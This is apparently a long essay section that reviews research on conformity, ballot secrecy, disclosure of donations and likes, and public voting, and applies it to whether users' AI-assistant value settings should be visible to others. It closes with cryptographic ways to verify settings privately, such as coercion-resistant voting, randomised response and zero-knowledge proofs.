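To isolate the effect of being watched, Perez-Truglia and Cruces sent 36,773 donors one of two letters that differed in a single sentence. Both versions listed the recipient's gift beside those of five nearby donors and explained how to search the website. One version said that the recipient's household was the only one in the area to get such a letter, and the other said that more households nearby had got one. Each statement was true for the households that received it. Both groups therefore learned the same kind of thing about their neighbours, but only the second group had reason to think that their neighbours had just learned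 how to look them up.

To isolate the effect of seeing others' contributions, they sent another 36,795 donors a list of what nine neighbours had given, without the address of the search page, and varied which neighbours were listed. The remaining donors got a placebo letter about the legal limits on contributions.

The effect of being more visible depended on the neighbours' politics. In dollars, it was roughly

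effect = −89 + 144 × *s*

where *s* is the share of local donors who supported the recipient's party.

| Local donors who backed the recipient's party | Effect of greater visibility on later gifts |
|---|---|
| 25% | −$53 |
| 50% | −$17 |
| 62% | about $0 |
| 75% | +$19 |

These are averages over everyone who was sent a letter, but most recipients probably threw it away. Perez-Truglia and Cruces estimated from a later survey that only 21.5 percent had read it, so they multiplied the effects by 4.6 to estimate the effect on those who did. After this adjustment, where 75 percent of neighbours backed one party, greater visibility cut the gifts of minority supporters by 41 percent and raised those of majority supporters by 15 percent.

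Both figures are imprecise. With standard errors of about 20 and 11 percentage points, the fall could be anywhere from 2 to 80 percent, and the rise could be zero. The effect also faded after the end of August. Perez-Truglia and Cruces could not assign people to neighbourhoods at random, so something else about those places might explain the pattern. But they found no similar pattern for race or income, or among people who got the placebo letter.

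Seeing other people's gifts had a different effect. When neighbours from a donor's own party had given $100 more on average, she gave about $3 more, or about $14 more after the same adjustment for unread mail. But for each extra name from her own party on the list, she gave about $5 less, perhaps because she thought the campaign needed her less. Gifts by supporters of the other party made almost no difference.

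Donors in a political minority gave less, and some gave nothing when they otherwise would have. There is no sign in the experiment that they began donating to the other side. Majority supporters may also have misrepresented themselves, by giving more than they would have unobserved. Each donor received a randomly chosen version of the letter, so the recipients of each version should have cared equally about their candidates.

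Donations were public before the letters went out, and 86 percent of donors surveyed knew it, but 40 percent thought most of their neighbours believed the records were confidential. The letters raised the chance that somebody would look. A disclosure rule that listed an adviser's settings in an obscure register might therefore affect her much less than one that displayed them under every email.

Perez-Truglia and Cruces suggest publishing only the initials of small donors, or making searches slightly costly. They mention that Norwegians searched tax records online far less once their searches were no longer anonymous. An AI provider could similarly tell users who has viewed their settings, which would deter nosy colleagues more than managers who feel entitled to look.

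### When X hid its likes

In June 2024 the social network X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing the public who had liked a post. In *When "Likers" Go Private*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found no increase in likes on reputationally risky posts after the change. An increase would be expected if users had been holding back because friends and employers could see their likes.

Chuai and colleagues collected 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Some accounts were risky, in that users might not want others to see them liking the posts. These belonged to politicians, political influencers, performers on the adult site OnlyFans, and people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, lists as extremists. The rest belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. After the change, likes on the risky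 accounts rose by 1.0 percent relative to likes on the others (95 percent confidence interval −2.3 to +4.3 percent). On the risky accounts alone, likes fell by 1.0 percent relative to reposts, which stayed public. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A large overall rise is therefore unlikely. Chuai and colleagues argue that the true effect is practically zero, meaning less than 1 percent in either direction, but their intervals are too wide to establish that.

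The likes weren't completely secret after the change, because a post's author could still see who had liked it. This probably explains little of the null result, since a politician rarely thinks less of someone for liking his posts, and most users have more to fear from their own friends. The author's access would matter more if the author were a colleague.

Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American users of X to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics. On abortion, immigration and other contentious topics, the average rating was 3 to 5 points higher if likes were private. It hardly changed for art or charities that fight hunger, though it also rose by almost 4 points for pop culture.

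They offer two main explanations for why this willingness didn't show up in the number of likes. People often fail to do what they say they would do. And a small number of very active users and automated accounts produce many of the likes, so a change among ordinary users would be hard to detect. Some users may also have been liking risky posts from a second account all along. These explanations are plausible, but Chuai and colleagues couldn't test them because they had only the totals for each post.

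About 47 percent of the people Chuai and colleagues surveyed learned from the survey itself that likes were private. The researchers doubt that this explains the null result, because people who had heard about the change in the news gave similar answers to everyone else. But people who didn't know about the change had no reason to behave differently, so their ignorance could have roughly halved any effect.

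The donation experiment suggests another possibility, that hiding likes encourages some people to like a post and discourages others. Suppose a politician's post gets 1,000 likes, 800 from people whose friends share his politics and 200 from people whose friends don't. When X hides the likes, the first group gives 3 percent fewer, because some of them had liked the post partly to be seen, and the second group gives 12 percent more. The post loses 24 likes and gains 24, so the total stays the same even though some people now express themselves more freely. The survey is some evidence against this, since its participants were on average more willing to like contentious posts in private.

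The result from X is therefore better evidence about totals than about individuals. A value setting also resembles a donation more than a like, because the user writes it deliberately and it may stay in place for months.

### Answering in front of a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny what they could plainly see. In a repeat of the experiment at Harvard, pictured in Scientific American's *Opinion and social pressure* (1955), seven students compared the lengths of lines. The experimenter had coached six of them to give the same wrong answers. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 uncoached subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8 percent of the rounds in which the group did.

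Some of these people may have feared looking foolish, while others may have begun to doubt their own eyes. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955. They predicted that the wish to meet other people's expectations would influence someone less if she thought nobody could identify her answer. But privacy shouldn't stop her from treating the group's answers as evidence.

Experiments that compared public with private answers support both predictions. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) describes one by Asch in which people followed the group in 43 percent of the misleading rounds when they answered aloud, but in only 12.5 percent when they answered privately. People under no group pressure made errors about 1 percent of the time, so privacy removed nearly three quarters of the group's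 influence. Privacy had less effect in other experiments. Conformity fell from 58 to 33 percent in one, and by about a sixth in Deutsch and Gerard's.

These experiments may overstate how much privacy reduces conformity. The real participant answered privately while everyone else spoke, which could have made her feel like an outsider and resist the group. Sowden and colleagues avoided this by having everyone in a group of four sometimes speak and sometimes type. Their 21 participants, all women, judged shades of grey. They still followed the group somewhat in private, and more in public.

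People still give in to this pressure, as they did in Asch's time. Franzen and Mader repeated his experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent. When they paid for correct answers, the rate fell only to 25 percent. They also asked political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38 percent. They did not compare public with private answers.

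In an older experiment, the psychologist Richard Crutchfield had people answer political questions anonymously, including whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 people who answered without group pressure, 19 percent agreed that it may. Of 50 who believed that others had agreed, 58 percent did. The groups were small, but the gap is large given that the answers were anonymous.

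Privacy protects what people express better than it protects how they form their opinions. Suppose an insurer announces that 380 of its 400 advisers put sales first. A new adviser might sincerely do the same in a setting that nobody will read, because she takes her colleagues' choices as a sign of what good advisers do. An insurer that wants to know what its advisers would value without this influence should ask them before publishing the totals.

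Asch's participants were among strangers and had little at stake once the experiment ended. Swiss referendums involve real political choices. Citizens vote in secret on many policies, and pollsters then ask a sample of them how they voted. The economist Patricia Funk compared the survey answers with the official results and found that they differed on some subjects, including immigration, where the survey answers were more liberal than the votes. Part of the gap may reflect who agrees to take part in surveys, so it doesn't measure exactly how many people misreported their vote. People also have less reason to worry about an interviewer's opinion of them than about their manager's.

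### When people doubt that a secret is safe

Voters usually have to take an official's word that nobody will trace their ballots, whereas laboratory participants can hear whether they are answering aloud. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2012) found that 25 percent of respondents in a nationally representative American survey did not believe their choices were kept secret. Social pressures seemed to influence these people's votes more. This is a correlation, so people who doubt secrecy may also differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

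How many people doubt that their votes are secret depends on the question. In a December 2010 survey reported in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019), only 12 percent said no when asked whether votes stay secret unless the voter tells someone. But 36 percent thought that politicians, union officials or their employers could find out without much difficulty how they had voted. Doubts were most common among people who had never voted.

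People who voted by post were also more doubtful, and some had good reason to be. Almost a quarter had someone else in the room while they filled in their ballot, and more than 6 percent showed it to somebody afterwards. Other people could also see the settings someone writes for an assistant at the kitchen table or in an open-plan office.

Doubts about secrecy can keep people from voting. In *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2011), Gerber, Huber and colleagues tested this with Connecticut's Secretary of State, whose office helps run the state's elections. A few days before the November 2010 election, they sent some registered voters letters about ballot secrecy. One version explained that nobody could match a ballot to a name, another said that poll workers may not ask people how they voted, and a third made both points.

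Among people who had registered since the 2004 election but had never voted, turnout was 17.0 percent without a letter and 20.4 percent with a secrecy letter. Letters from the same office that didn't mention secrecy had almost no effect on this group, so official mail alone doesn't explain the increase. Appeals to civic duty raised turnout by about 1 percentage point, but the experiment was too small to show that secrecy was the better message. The secrecy letters had no clear effect on people who had voted before.

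The increase in turnout suggests that some non-voters had real doubts about secrecy and weren't just using them as an excuse for staying at home. It doesn't show whether the new voters chose sincerely, or whether any existing voters had been choosing a candidate to please someone else.

The people who worry most about secrecy may also hold the most unpopular views. Dowling and colleagues cite a field experiment in which officials made polling places more private. Confidence that votes were secret rose, mostly among the local political minority. These are the same kind of people who gave less when their neighbours could look them up.

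A privacy rule for AI assistants would therefore need a plain explanation, just as an audit rule would. The explanation may matter most to people who have never written any settings, since they would have the least experience of how the system works. It also has to be true, because if an employer told his staff that he couldn't search their custom instructions and Microsoft then made them searchable, he would have to correct himself, and they might not believe him the next time.

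### What people tell ChatGPT

Users of AI assistants also doubt that their conversations are private, but many discuss sensitive matters anyway. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT. They rated their agreement with a statement that their chats would stay private at an average of 40, on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Of them, 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47 percent had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35 percent about personal finances and 27 percent about their mental health.

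This seems to contradict the evidence from voting, but users get something in return for taking the risk. A person who describes her symptoms may get useful advice within seconds, whereas a voter's ballot almost never changes the result. She may also be less worried about a distant company than about someone she knows.

Tran and colleagues showed each user 30 short scenarios in which someone received the user's ChatGPT conversations. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company, a technology company or a government agency made no detectable difference. Users cared more about whether they had been told and whether identifying details had been removed. But none of the recipients was an employer, a relative or a neighbour, so the scenarios didn't test the audiences that matter most for conformity.

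The survey also can't show what people left out. A user who asked ChatGPT about his sleep might not have mentioned his drinking. Only 19 percent had discussed politics and 9 percent religion, but those who hadn't may have had no reason to ask a chatbot about either. People too worried about privacy to use ChatGPT would not have been in the sample.

A better test would vary who can see the settings. An insurer could tell half of its advisers, chosen at random, that their manager will be able to read their assistants' settings, and truthfully tell the other half that he won't. Researchers could then compare the two groups' settings without showing the manager any adviser's settings until the experiment was over. They would need to protect the advisers from any consequences, or they might measure fear of dismissal instead of conformity.

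### Users in the majority and in the minority

If users respond to an audience as donors did, visible settings would make a group look more united than it is. The letters in the donation experiment changed how many people gave as well as how much. After the same adjustment for unread mail, about 15 percent fewer minority supporters gave, and about 12 percent more majority supporters did.

Suppose 75 of an insurer's 100 advisers prefer to put sales first and 25 prefer honesty. Suppose also that 40 percent of each group would write a setting expressing that preference if it were private. They would write 30 settings for sales and 10 for honesty. If visibility had the same effect as the letters, they would write about 34 for sales and eight or nine for honesty, and honesty's share of the settings would fall from 25 to 20 percent.

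Nobody knows whether these proportions would hold for AI value settings. The effect might be larger, since a line under every email is harder to overlook than a government website. It might be smaller, because a donor who gives less loses only the satisfaction of giving, while an adviser who hides her values gets an assistant that works against those values all day.

The distortion could also reinforce itself. New advisers who saw so few settings for honesty might conclude that it was unusual, or even unprofessional. In Asch's and Crutchfield's experiments, people went along with a group partly because they took its answers as evidence, and here the evidence would already be skewed. Assuming their letters doubled the visibility of donations, Perez-Truglia and Cruces calculate that conformity makes the difference between Democratic and Republican areas about 20 percent larger than it would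 otherwise be.

Which values the majority approves of depends on who can see the settings. Honesty may be a minority value in the sales office, but most customers would approve of it. If only customers could see the settings, more advisers would probably claim to put honesty first, including some who don't mean it. That wouldn't necessarily mean they treated customers better. If the manager could see the settings too, many advisers would worry more about his opinion than the customers', because they deal with him every day and he can affect their careers even without making threats.

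The same user can be in the majority at work and in the minority at home. A vegetarian in a farming village might be willing to show her colleagues in the city, but not her neighbours, that her assistant avoids recommending meat. If the setting were public, both groups could see it. She could give up the setting, as some donors did, or keep it and accept her neighbours' disapproval.

She could also leave the public setting blank and type "no meat, please" whenever she asks for a recipe. Similarly, the insurance adviser could declare that she puts sales first, then ask for an honest answer in each conversation. This resembles using a second account on X. Repeating the requests would be tedious but necessary, because an assistant that follows OpenAI's Model Spec shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. The adviser's employer might still find her requests in the chat logs,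 but customers would see only her declared setting and wrongly conclude that she puts sales first.

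## Does public choice make people more considerate of others?

Letting customers see an insurance adviser's value setting can make her hide her values, but it might also make her treat customers better. Suppose she earns commission and would put sales first if her setting were private. If customers could see it, she might choose honesty instead, and her assistant would then tell them when a policy they already have covers accidents. Mill predicted that voting in public would likewise make voters more considerate of others. Real elections are a poor test of his prediction because some people who vote in public do so under threat, and researchers rarely know which choice would serve a particular voter's own interests.

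In *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, Morton and Ou (2019) avoided both problems by paying students at a large American university to vote in a laboratory.

### An election without bribes or threats

Each session had ten student voters, six in a majority and four in a minority. They could vote for party A, vote for party B or abstain, and their pay depended on which party won. Voting cost $2. One ballot drawn at random decided the winner, so every vote shifted the odds. The students played 24 rounds, eight under each of three pay schedules, and Morton and Ou paid them for one round picked at random.

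Under two of the schedules, members of the majority earned more if A won, but the group as a whole did better if B won. A win for B raised the ten voters' total pay from $170 to $200 and more than tripled the lowest pay. Under the "equal" schedule, it cost each member of the majority $5 and gave everyone the same pay. Under the "unequal" schedule, it cost each of them $7 and gave members of the minority more than members of the majority. In the control schedule, every voter had $15 at stake, so A was better for the group only because more people gained from it.

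| Schedule | Majority's pay if A wins / B wins | Minority's pay if A wins / B wins | Vote against self-interest | In secret | In public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $20 / $5 | $5 / $20 | Minority voting for A | under 1% | 11% |
| Equal | $25 / $20 | $5 / $20 | Majority voting for B | 6% | 6% |
| Unequal | $25 / $18 | $5 / $23 | Majority voting for B | 12% | 38% |

In the secret elections, students sealed their choices in envelopes, and another student in a separate room worked out their pay from ID numbers, so not even the experimenters knew who had voted for what. In the public elections, students chose behind screens, then walked to the front one at a time with a coloured envelope while the experimenters wrote each choice on a board. Nobody could change a vote after seeing the others. The students didn't know one another and weren't allowed to talk, which made bribery or threats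 difficult.

Under the unequal schedule, making votes public roughly tripled the majority's votes for B, and B's chance of winning rose from 47 to 74 percent. Under the equal schedule, neither changed noticeably.

Some of the 27 points came from people acting in their own interest. Members of the minority stood to gain $18 if B won under the unequal schedule, yet they abstained 42 percent of the time in secret, compared with only 3 percent in public. Based on these averages, the majority's change in behaviour alone would have raised B's chance of winning by about 20 points.

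Oddly, publicity mattered only when generosity cost more. Morton and Ou had expected the majority to make more sacrifices under the equal schedule, because people dislike ending up worse off than those they help. The order may have contributed, since the students always played the unequal schedule last, after 16 rounds of watching one another. The *Supplemental Online Appendix* reports further sessions in which the schedules and groups changed from round to round. In those sessions, people voted against their own interest for the better option 15 percent of the time in public and 4 percent in secret. Publicity therefore has an effect even without the fixed order, but the gap between 38 and 12 percent may overstate its usual size.

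The sample was also very small. The main public result comes from two sessions with 20 students, 12 of them in the majority. Those 12 made 96 choices under the unequal schedule, so five consistently generous people could have produced all the votes for B. Morton and Ou couldn't account for repeated choices by the same person in their statistical tests, because their privacy procedures kept them from linking choices to individuals. A student who gives up a few dollars among strangers also loses much less than an adviser who gives up commission every month.

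### Care or posturing

Someone who votes generously in public may care more about others at that moment, or may only want to appear to. Two of Morton and Ou's further tests suggest that wanting to look generous mattered a great deal. When the experimenters could see each vote but the other students couldn't, members of the majority chose B only 1 percent of the time under the unequal schedule. A confidential auditor might have equally little effect on users' generosity, though an auditor who could impose penalties would be harder to ignore than an experimenter.

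In the other test, students played the equal schedule for 16 rounds. In the last eight, members of the majority abstained 75 percent of the time in public and 56 percent in secret. Abstaining let them avoid looking selfish without helping anyone. This result comes from only one public and one secret session, but a participant elsewhere in the study described a similar motive. This student abstained more when nobody was watching because they felt no need to look generous.

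The best evidence of real care comes from a second experiment, in which 60 students tried both public and secret voting under the equal schedule and then chose, by secret ballot, which to use in later rounds. Public voting tended to favour B, so members of the majority could expect to lose money from it. But a third of their votes were for public voting, and because the ballot was secret, those votes can't have been meant to impress the group. Luck may have misled some of these students, because the random draw sometimes made A win more often in public. But even where A had won 20 percentage points more often in secret than in public, more than a fifth preferred public voting.

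Behaving well in public may also make people more selfish in private afterwards, as Hong, Tirole and Zhang argue in *Moral Licensing*. Making more of life public can reduce good behaviour both in public and in private, because keeping up appearances becomes harder. An adviser who showed clients that their AI assistant was set to be honest might feel freer to be less scrupulous on the telephone.

If she chooses honesty only to impress people, her assistant still applies the setting and tells the customer that the two policies overlap, so her motive matters less to the customer. A politician's insincere speech doesn't automatically lead to action in this way. But if she can type "leave out the overlap" in a chat that customers never see, the visible setting gives them no more assurance than a speech would.

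### Central bankers on the record

The US Federal Reserve provides a test with more experienced people and higher stakes. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Staff had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, but most members believed that no verbatim record survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the Fed had kept transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years, so members now knew that their words would become public.

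*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to compare what members said before and after the change. It found that members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) extended the comparison to 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, the Fed's governors, who work in Washington, disagreed with the chair's choice of interest rate 29 percent of the time. Their disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points afterwards, allowing for economic conditions. It fell by less among the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks.

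Members were even more guarded in their official votes. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that between 1989 and 1997 voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8 percent of the time but dissented in only 7.5 percent of official votes. They may have been protecting the institution as well as themselves, since frequent dissents could weaken confidence in the Fed. Meade also cites research that found dissent in 40 percent of the US Supreme Court's private conference votes in the late 1800s and 9 percent of its published decisions.

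Publication also seems to have made members prepare more. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) analysed the language of 19 members over the four years before and after the change. In their prepared remarks on the economy, members cited 53 percent more numbers after the change. But in the less scripted discussion of what to do about interest rates, each member asked 29 percent fewer questions and made 16 percent fewer, though longer, statements.

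Other things changed in those years, and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans, who had less need to prove themselves. After the change, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the prepared discussion than veterans did. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions and were less likely to dissent. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, still took up newcomers' topics more often than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

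Posturing could even improve decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that members hid their leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased, and that publicity made their recommendations correct more often overall, though less often in booms. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate directly, so this result depends heavily on the researchers' model for inferring it.

These studies measure diligence and candour, which are not the same as consideration for others. They also show that people respond to particular audiences. After the change, regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely. That may have been considerate towards local workers, but the committee sets one rate for the whole country.

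### Parliaments and open-air assemblies

Legislators are also watched by their party leaders. The upper house of the Swiss parliament voted by raised hands until 2014, when it introduced electronic voting and began to publish how each member had voted on certain questions. In a 2018 study, the economists Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer used video recordings to work out the earlier votes. They found that members followed their party more closely after the records were published. Voters could already watch the videos, but the published lists made it much easier for everyone, including party leaders, to check how members had voted.

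Some parliaments allow secret votes in certain cases for this reason. According to Morton and Ou, a fifth of the members of the European Parliament can demand a secret ballot, and the US Congress, which holds most votes in public, often uses secret ballots to assign members to committees. A legislator who defies her party for the sake of people outside it is being considerate, but she risks more when her vote is public.

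In two Swiss cantons, Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, citizens still pass laws by raising their hands at an open-air assembly. In 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted this way to keep women out of cantonal votes, but Switzerland's highest court overruled them later that year. Women could watch the men deciding for them, much as Mill had wanted, but most of those men had neighbours who agreed with them.

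Evidence from Glarus points the other way. Men there rejected votes for women in a secret national ballot in February 1971, then accepted them for the canton at their open assembly later that year. By then women's suffrage had passed nationally, so opinion in Glarus may have shifted, or opponents may have given up. Officials at these assemblies usually judge the majority by eye and keep no record of individual votes, so it is hard to tell how voting in public affected either decision.

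### When observers agree on what is considerate

The students in Morton and Ou's study could tell from the pay schedule which party was better for the group, and the finding depends on this. Publicity can make people more considerate only if the observers whose opinion they care about agree on which choice is considerate. Otherwise people have reason to choose whatever their own circle prefers, or to make no choice.

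The Fed's experience fits this condition. Publicity led newcomers to bring more data, which everyone agrees central bankers should study. It also led them to side with the chairman on the right interest rate, a question on which experts often disagree.

In *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) had participants at the University of California, Berkeley, vote on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Public voting nearly doubled abstention and reduced support for the socially stigmatized option. People sharply disagree about what consideration requires on this question, so some could see these changes as growing consideration and others as intimidation.

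A setting that ranks honesty above profit nearly meets the condition. Almost all customers would agree that an adviser should tell them about cover they already have, and few managers would argue the opposite in public. The adviser is also in a similar position to the majority in the experiment, since she gives up some commission and the customer saves the price of a policy. If customers could see her setting, she would have a reason to choose honesty. Advisers on a fixed salary lose little by being honest, and they might write a setting they would otherwise not have bothered with, just as members of the minority turned out to vote.

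The condition can still fail inside the office. A manager might call the same setting disloyal, and the adviser could care more about his opinion than about that of a customer she will never meet. A small change in wording can also divide customers. Many would approve of "honesty above profit", but "honesty above tact" would please some and hurt others, such as a widow asking why her husband's policy won't pay out.

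Making value settings public can't make a user more considerate when she is ranking tradition against self-direction, because neither value is the considerate one. The two conflict in Schwartz's theory. Suppose a user asks her assistant whether to take over her parents' farm or study abroad. If she ranks tradition first, her grandparents may think she is loyal, while her friends may think she is failing to think for herself. She would have a reason to put tradition first if only her grandparents could see the setting, and to put self-direction first if only her friends could. If both could see it, she might leave the setting blank, and her assistant would then advise her without knowing what she values.

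## Can settings be checked without being revealed?

An insurance customer who wants to know whether an adviser's assistant puts honesty before sales needs only that one fact about the adviser's settings and a reason to believe it. If software could provide both without revealing anything to the adviser's manager, the adviser would have less reason to hide her values or leave the setting blank. Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem in elections since the 1980s. They want voters to be able to check that officials counted their votes without being able to prove to anyone else how they voted.

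### Checking a vote without keeping a receipt

In one common design, each voter encrypts her choice and posts it on a public website, where she can check that nobody has changed it. Several servers then shuffle the encrypted votes before decrypting them, so anyone can count the votes without being able to match one to a voter.

A coercer can still get round this. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson explain in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2013) that he can give the voter an encrypted vote for his candidate and look for it on the website, or demand her secret key. Benaloh and Tuinstra had found in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994) that all earlier verifiable systems let voters carry away proof of their choices. They wanted a system with *receipt-freeness*, in which a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to. Receipt-freeness builds compulsory secrecy into the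 software, but it is easy to get wrong. Hirt and Sako later showed in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* that a protocol by Benaloh and Tuinstra was not receipt-free.

Even a system without receipts leaves a coercer with other options. Juels and colleagues describe three, and each has a counterpart in an office:

| Attack | In an election | With an assistant's settings |
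|---|---|---|
| Forced abstention | The coercer sees who voted and punishes them | The manager tells the adviser to leave her settings blank and checks that she has |
| Randomisation | The voter has to submit a randomly completed ballot | The manager makes her use settings drawn at random |
| Simulation | The coercer takes the voter's key and votes for her | The manager takes her password and writes the settings himself |

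Juels and colleagues call a system *coercion-resistant* if the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed him. In their system, each voter receives a secret code when she registers, and if a coercer demands it, she gives him a false one. The website accepts the vote he casts with the false code, and she casts her own with the real one. Officials later compare the encrypted codes with the encrypted register and discard votes with false codes, without learning whose they were.

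The voter must be able to register without the coercer interfering. The officials' work also grows with the square of the number of voters, so an election with a million voters needs something like a trillion comparisons.

An AI company could similarly give the adviser a second password that opened a decoy configuration. Her manager would log in and see settings that put sales first. But the decoy would be easier to detect than a discarded vote, whose absence is hidden in the total. The manager could ask the assistant a customer's question and compare its answer with the emails she sends. Her employer could also reasonably object to paying for software that deceives it.

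### Three ballots for every voter

Rivest and Smith, in *Three Voting Protocols*, try to get similar protection with paper alone. In their ThreeBallot system, each voter fills in three ballots. She marks a candidate on two ballots to vote for him, or on one to vote against him. A machine checks that every candidate has one or two marks, copies whichever ballot she chooses for her to take home, and drops all three originals into the box. Officials then publish all the ballots, each with its own random number, and she can check that the one matching her copy is there.

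Suppose a vote buyer supports Bob and wants a receipt with a mark for Bob and none for Ann. A voter who prefers Ann can fill in her ballots like this and copy the first:

| Candidate | Ballot 1 (copied) | Ballot 2 | Ballot 3 | Marks | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | | X | X | 2 | For |
| Bob | X | | | 1 | Against |

The voter gives the buyer the receipt he asked for but still votes for Ann. Every voter gives every candidate at least one mark, so officials subtract the number of voters from each candidate's marks to get that candidate's votes. If 100 people vote and Ann has 160 marks, 60 voted for her.

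In *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt found that dishonest officials working with ten dishonest voters could switch ten honest votes without anyone noticing, even if all the honest voters checked their receipts. The receipts would seem to make this unlikely, because each secretly altered ballot has a one-in-three chance of being one that a voter copied. If every voter checked, someone who altered ten ballots would seem to have less than a 2 percent chance of escaping notice.

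Another problem is that long ballots make vote buying easier. A buyer can tell a voter how to mark all three ballots, then look for those patterns among the published ones. This fails only if many other people happen to use the same patterns. With two candidates there are four ways to mark a ballot, but with the 33 who ran for president of Congo in 2006 there would have been more than eight billion. A buyer with a receipt can also work out which other two ballots belong with it by ruling out combinations that give any candidate no marks or three. On ballots with only 11 to 17 yes-or-no questions, this typically reconstructs about 90 percent of votes. Rivest (2008) concedes in *The ThreeBallot Voting System* that the scheme is more academic than practical.

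A full set of value settings can identify a user even more easily than a long ballot can identify a voter. If a user scores 19 values from 0 to 9, there are 10<sup>19</sup> possible configurations, more than a billion for every person alive. An insurer that published its advisers' full configurations, even without names, would therefore give each adviser something close to a receipt. Rivest and Smith's remedy for long ballots is to put each item on a separate ballot. The insurer could likewise publish the scores for each value separately, so that each entry would be one of only ten possible scores.

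Free text is harder to protect. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their system because a coercer can tell a voter to write in a random string and then look for it in the results. A manager could do the same by having each adviser add an odd phrase, such as "mind the purple heron", to her custom instructions.

### Counting settings with a coin

An insurer that wants to publish only a total can use *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. Suppose it wants to know how many of its 400 advisers put honesty first. Each adviser's assistant secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant reports the true setting. If it lands tails, the assistant tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. On average, half the reports are true and half are random, so

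observed share = ½ × true share + ½ × ½

and therefore

true share = 2 × observed share − ½.

If 35 percent of the reports say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.20, or 20 percent. To see why, suppose 80 of the 400 advisers put honesty first. On average, their assistants would report 60 yeses, and the other 320 advisers' assistants would report 80. The total is 140 yeses, which is 35 percent of the 400 reports.

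An adviser whose assistant reports yes can truthfully say that the coin may have produced that answer, but her manager still learns that she is more likely to put honesty first than an adviser with a no. Of the 140 advisers with a yes, 60 put honesty first, or 43 percent, compared with 20 of the 260 with a no, or 8 percent. More random answers would narrow this gap but make the estimated share of advisers who put honesty first less precise. Even at the current level of randomness, chance could easily move the estimate for 400 advisers by eight points. For a team of eight, the estimate could be wrong by 60 points, so a manager could not learn much about his own small team.

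The assistant must store its random answer and reuse it, rather than toss a new coin every month. Otherwise, over a year, an adviser who put honesty first would get about nine yeses and one who didn't would get about three, so their manager could tell them apart. Google's engineers stored and reused answers in this way when they used randomised response to collect statistics from the Chrome browser.

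### Proving that a setting is within limits

A customer can learn little about her own adviser from a total. The adviser could tell her more with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A well-known example uses two balls, one red and one green, and a man who can't tell these colours apart. A friend wants to convince him that the balls differ without telling him which is which. He puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

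Software can do something similar with a number. Suppose advisers give their own commission a weight from 0 to 15, and a regulator allows weights up to 7. The adviser's assistant first makes a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of putting the number in a sealed envelope, so that she can't change it later. Call the number *s*. The assistant then proves that

*s* = 4*a* + 2*b* + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each either 0 or 1. It commits to these three digits separately and proves that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which. A weight of 5 passes because it equals 4 + 1. A weight of 9 can't pass, because the three digits can't add up to more than 7. The customer learns that the weight is legal, but not whether it is 0, 5 or 7.

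This works for numbers like those in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value profiles, but not for a phrase like the landlord's "people who share our way of life". The proof also covers only the number in the envelope, and the assistant might be using a different one. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a model used the number in the envelope to write its answer, but for a large model this takes far more computing than writing the answer.

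### Hiding settings from the provider

With *attested private computing*, users no longer have to rely only on the provider's promise not to look at their settings.

The provider runs the model in a sealed part of a server, which encrypts its memory so that the provider's staff can't read it. The server's chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program running there. The adviser's phone compares this statement with a public list of approved programs before sending anything. It then encrypts her settings and question so that only the approved program can open them. The program answers and deletes the data.

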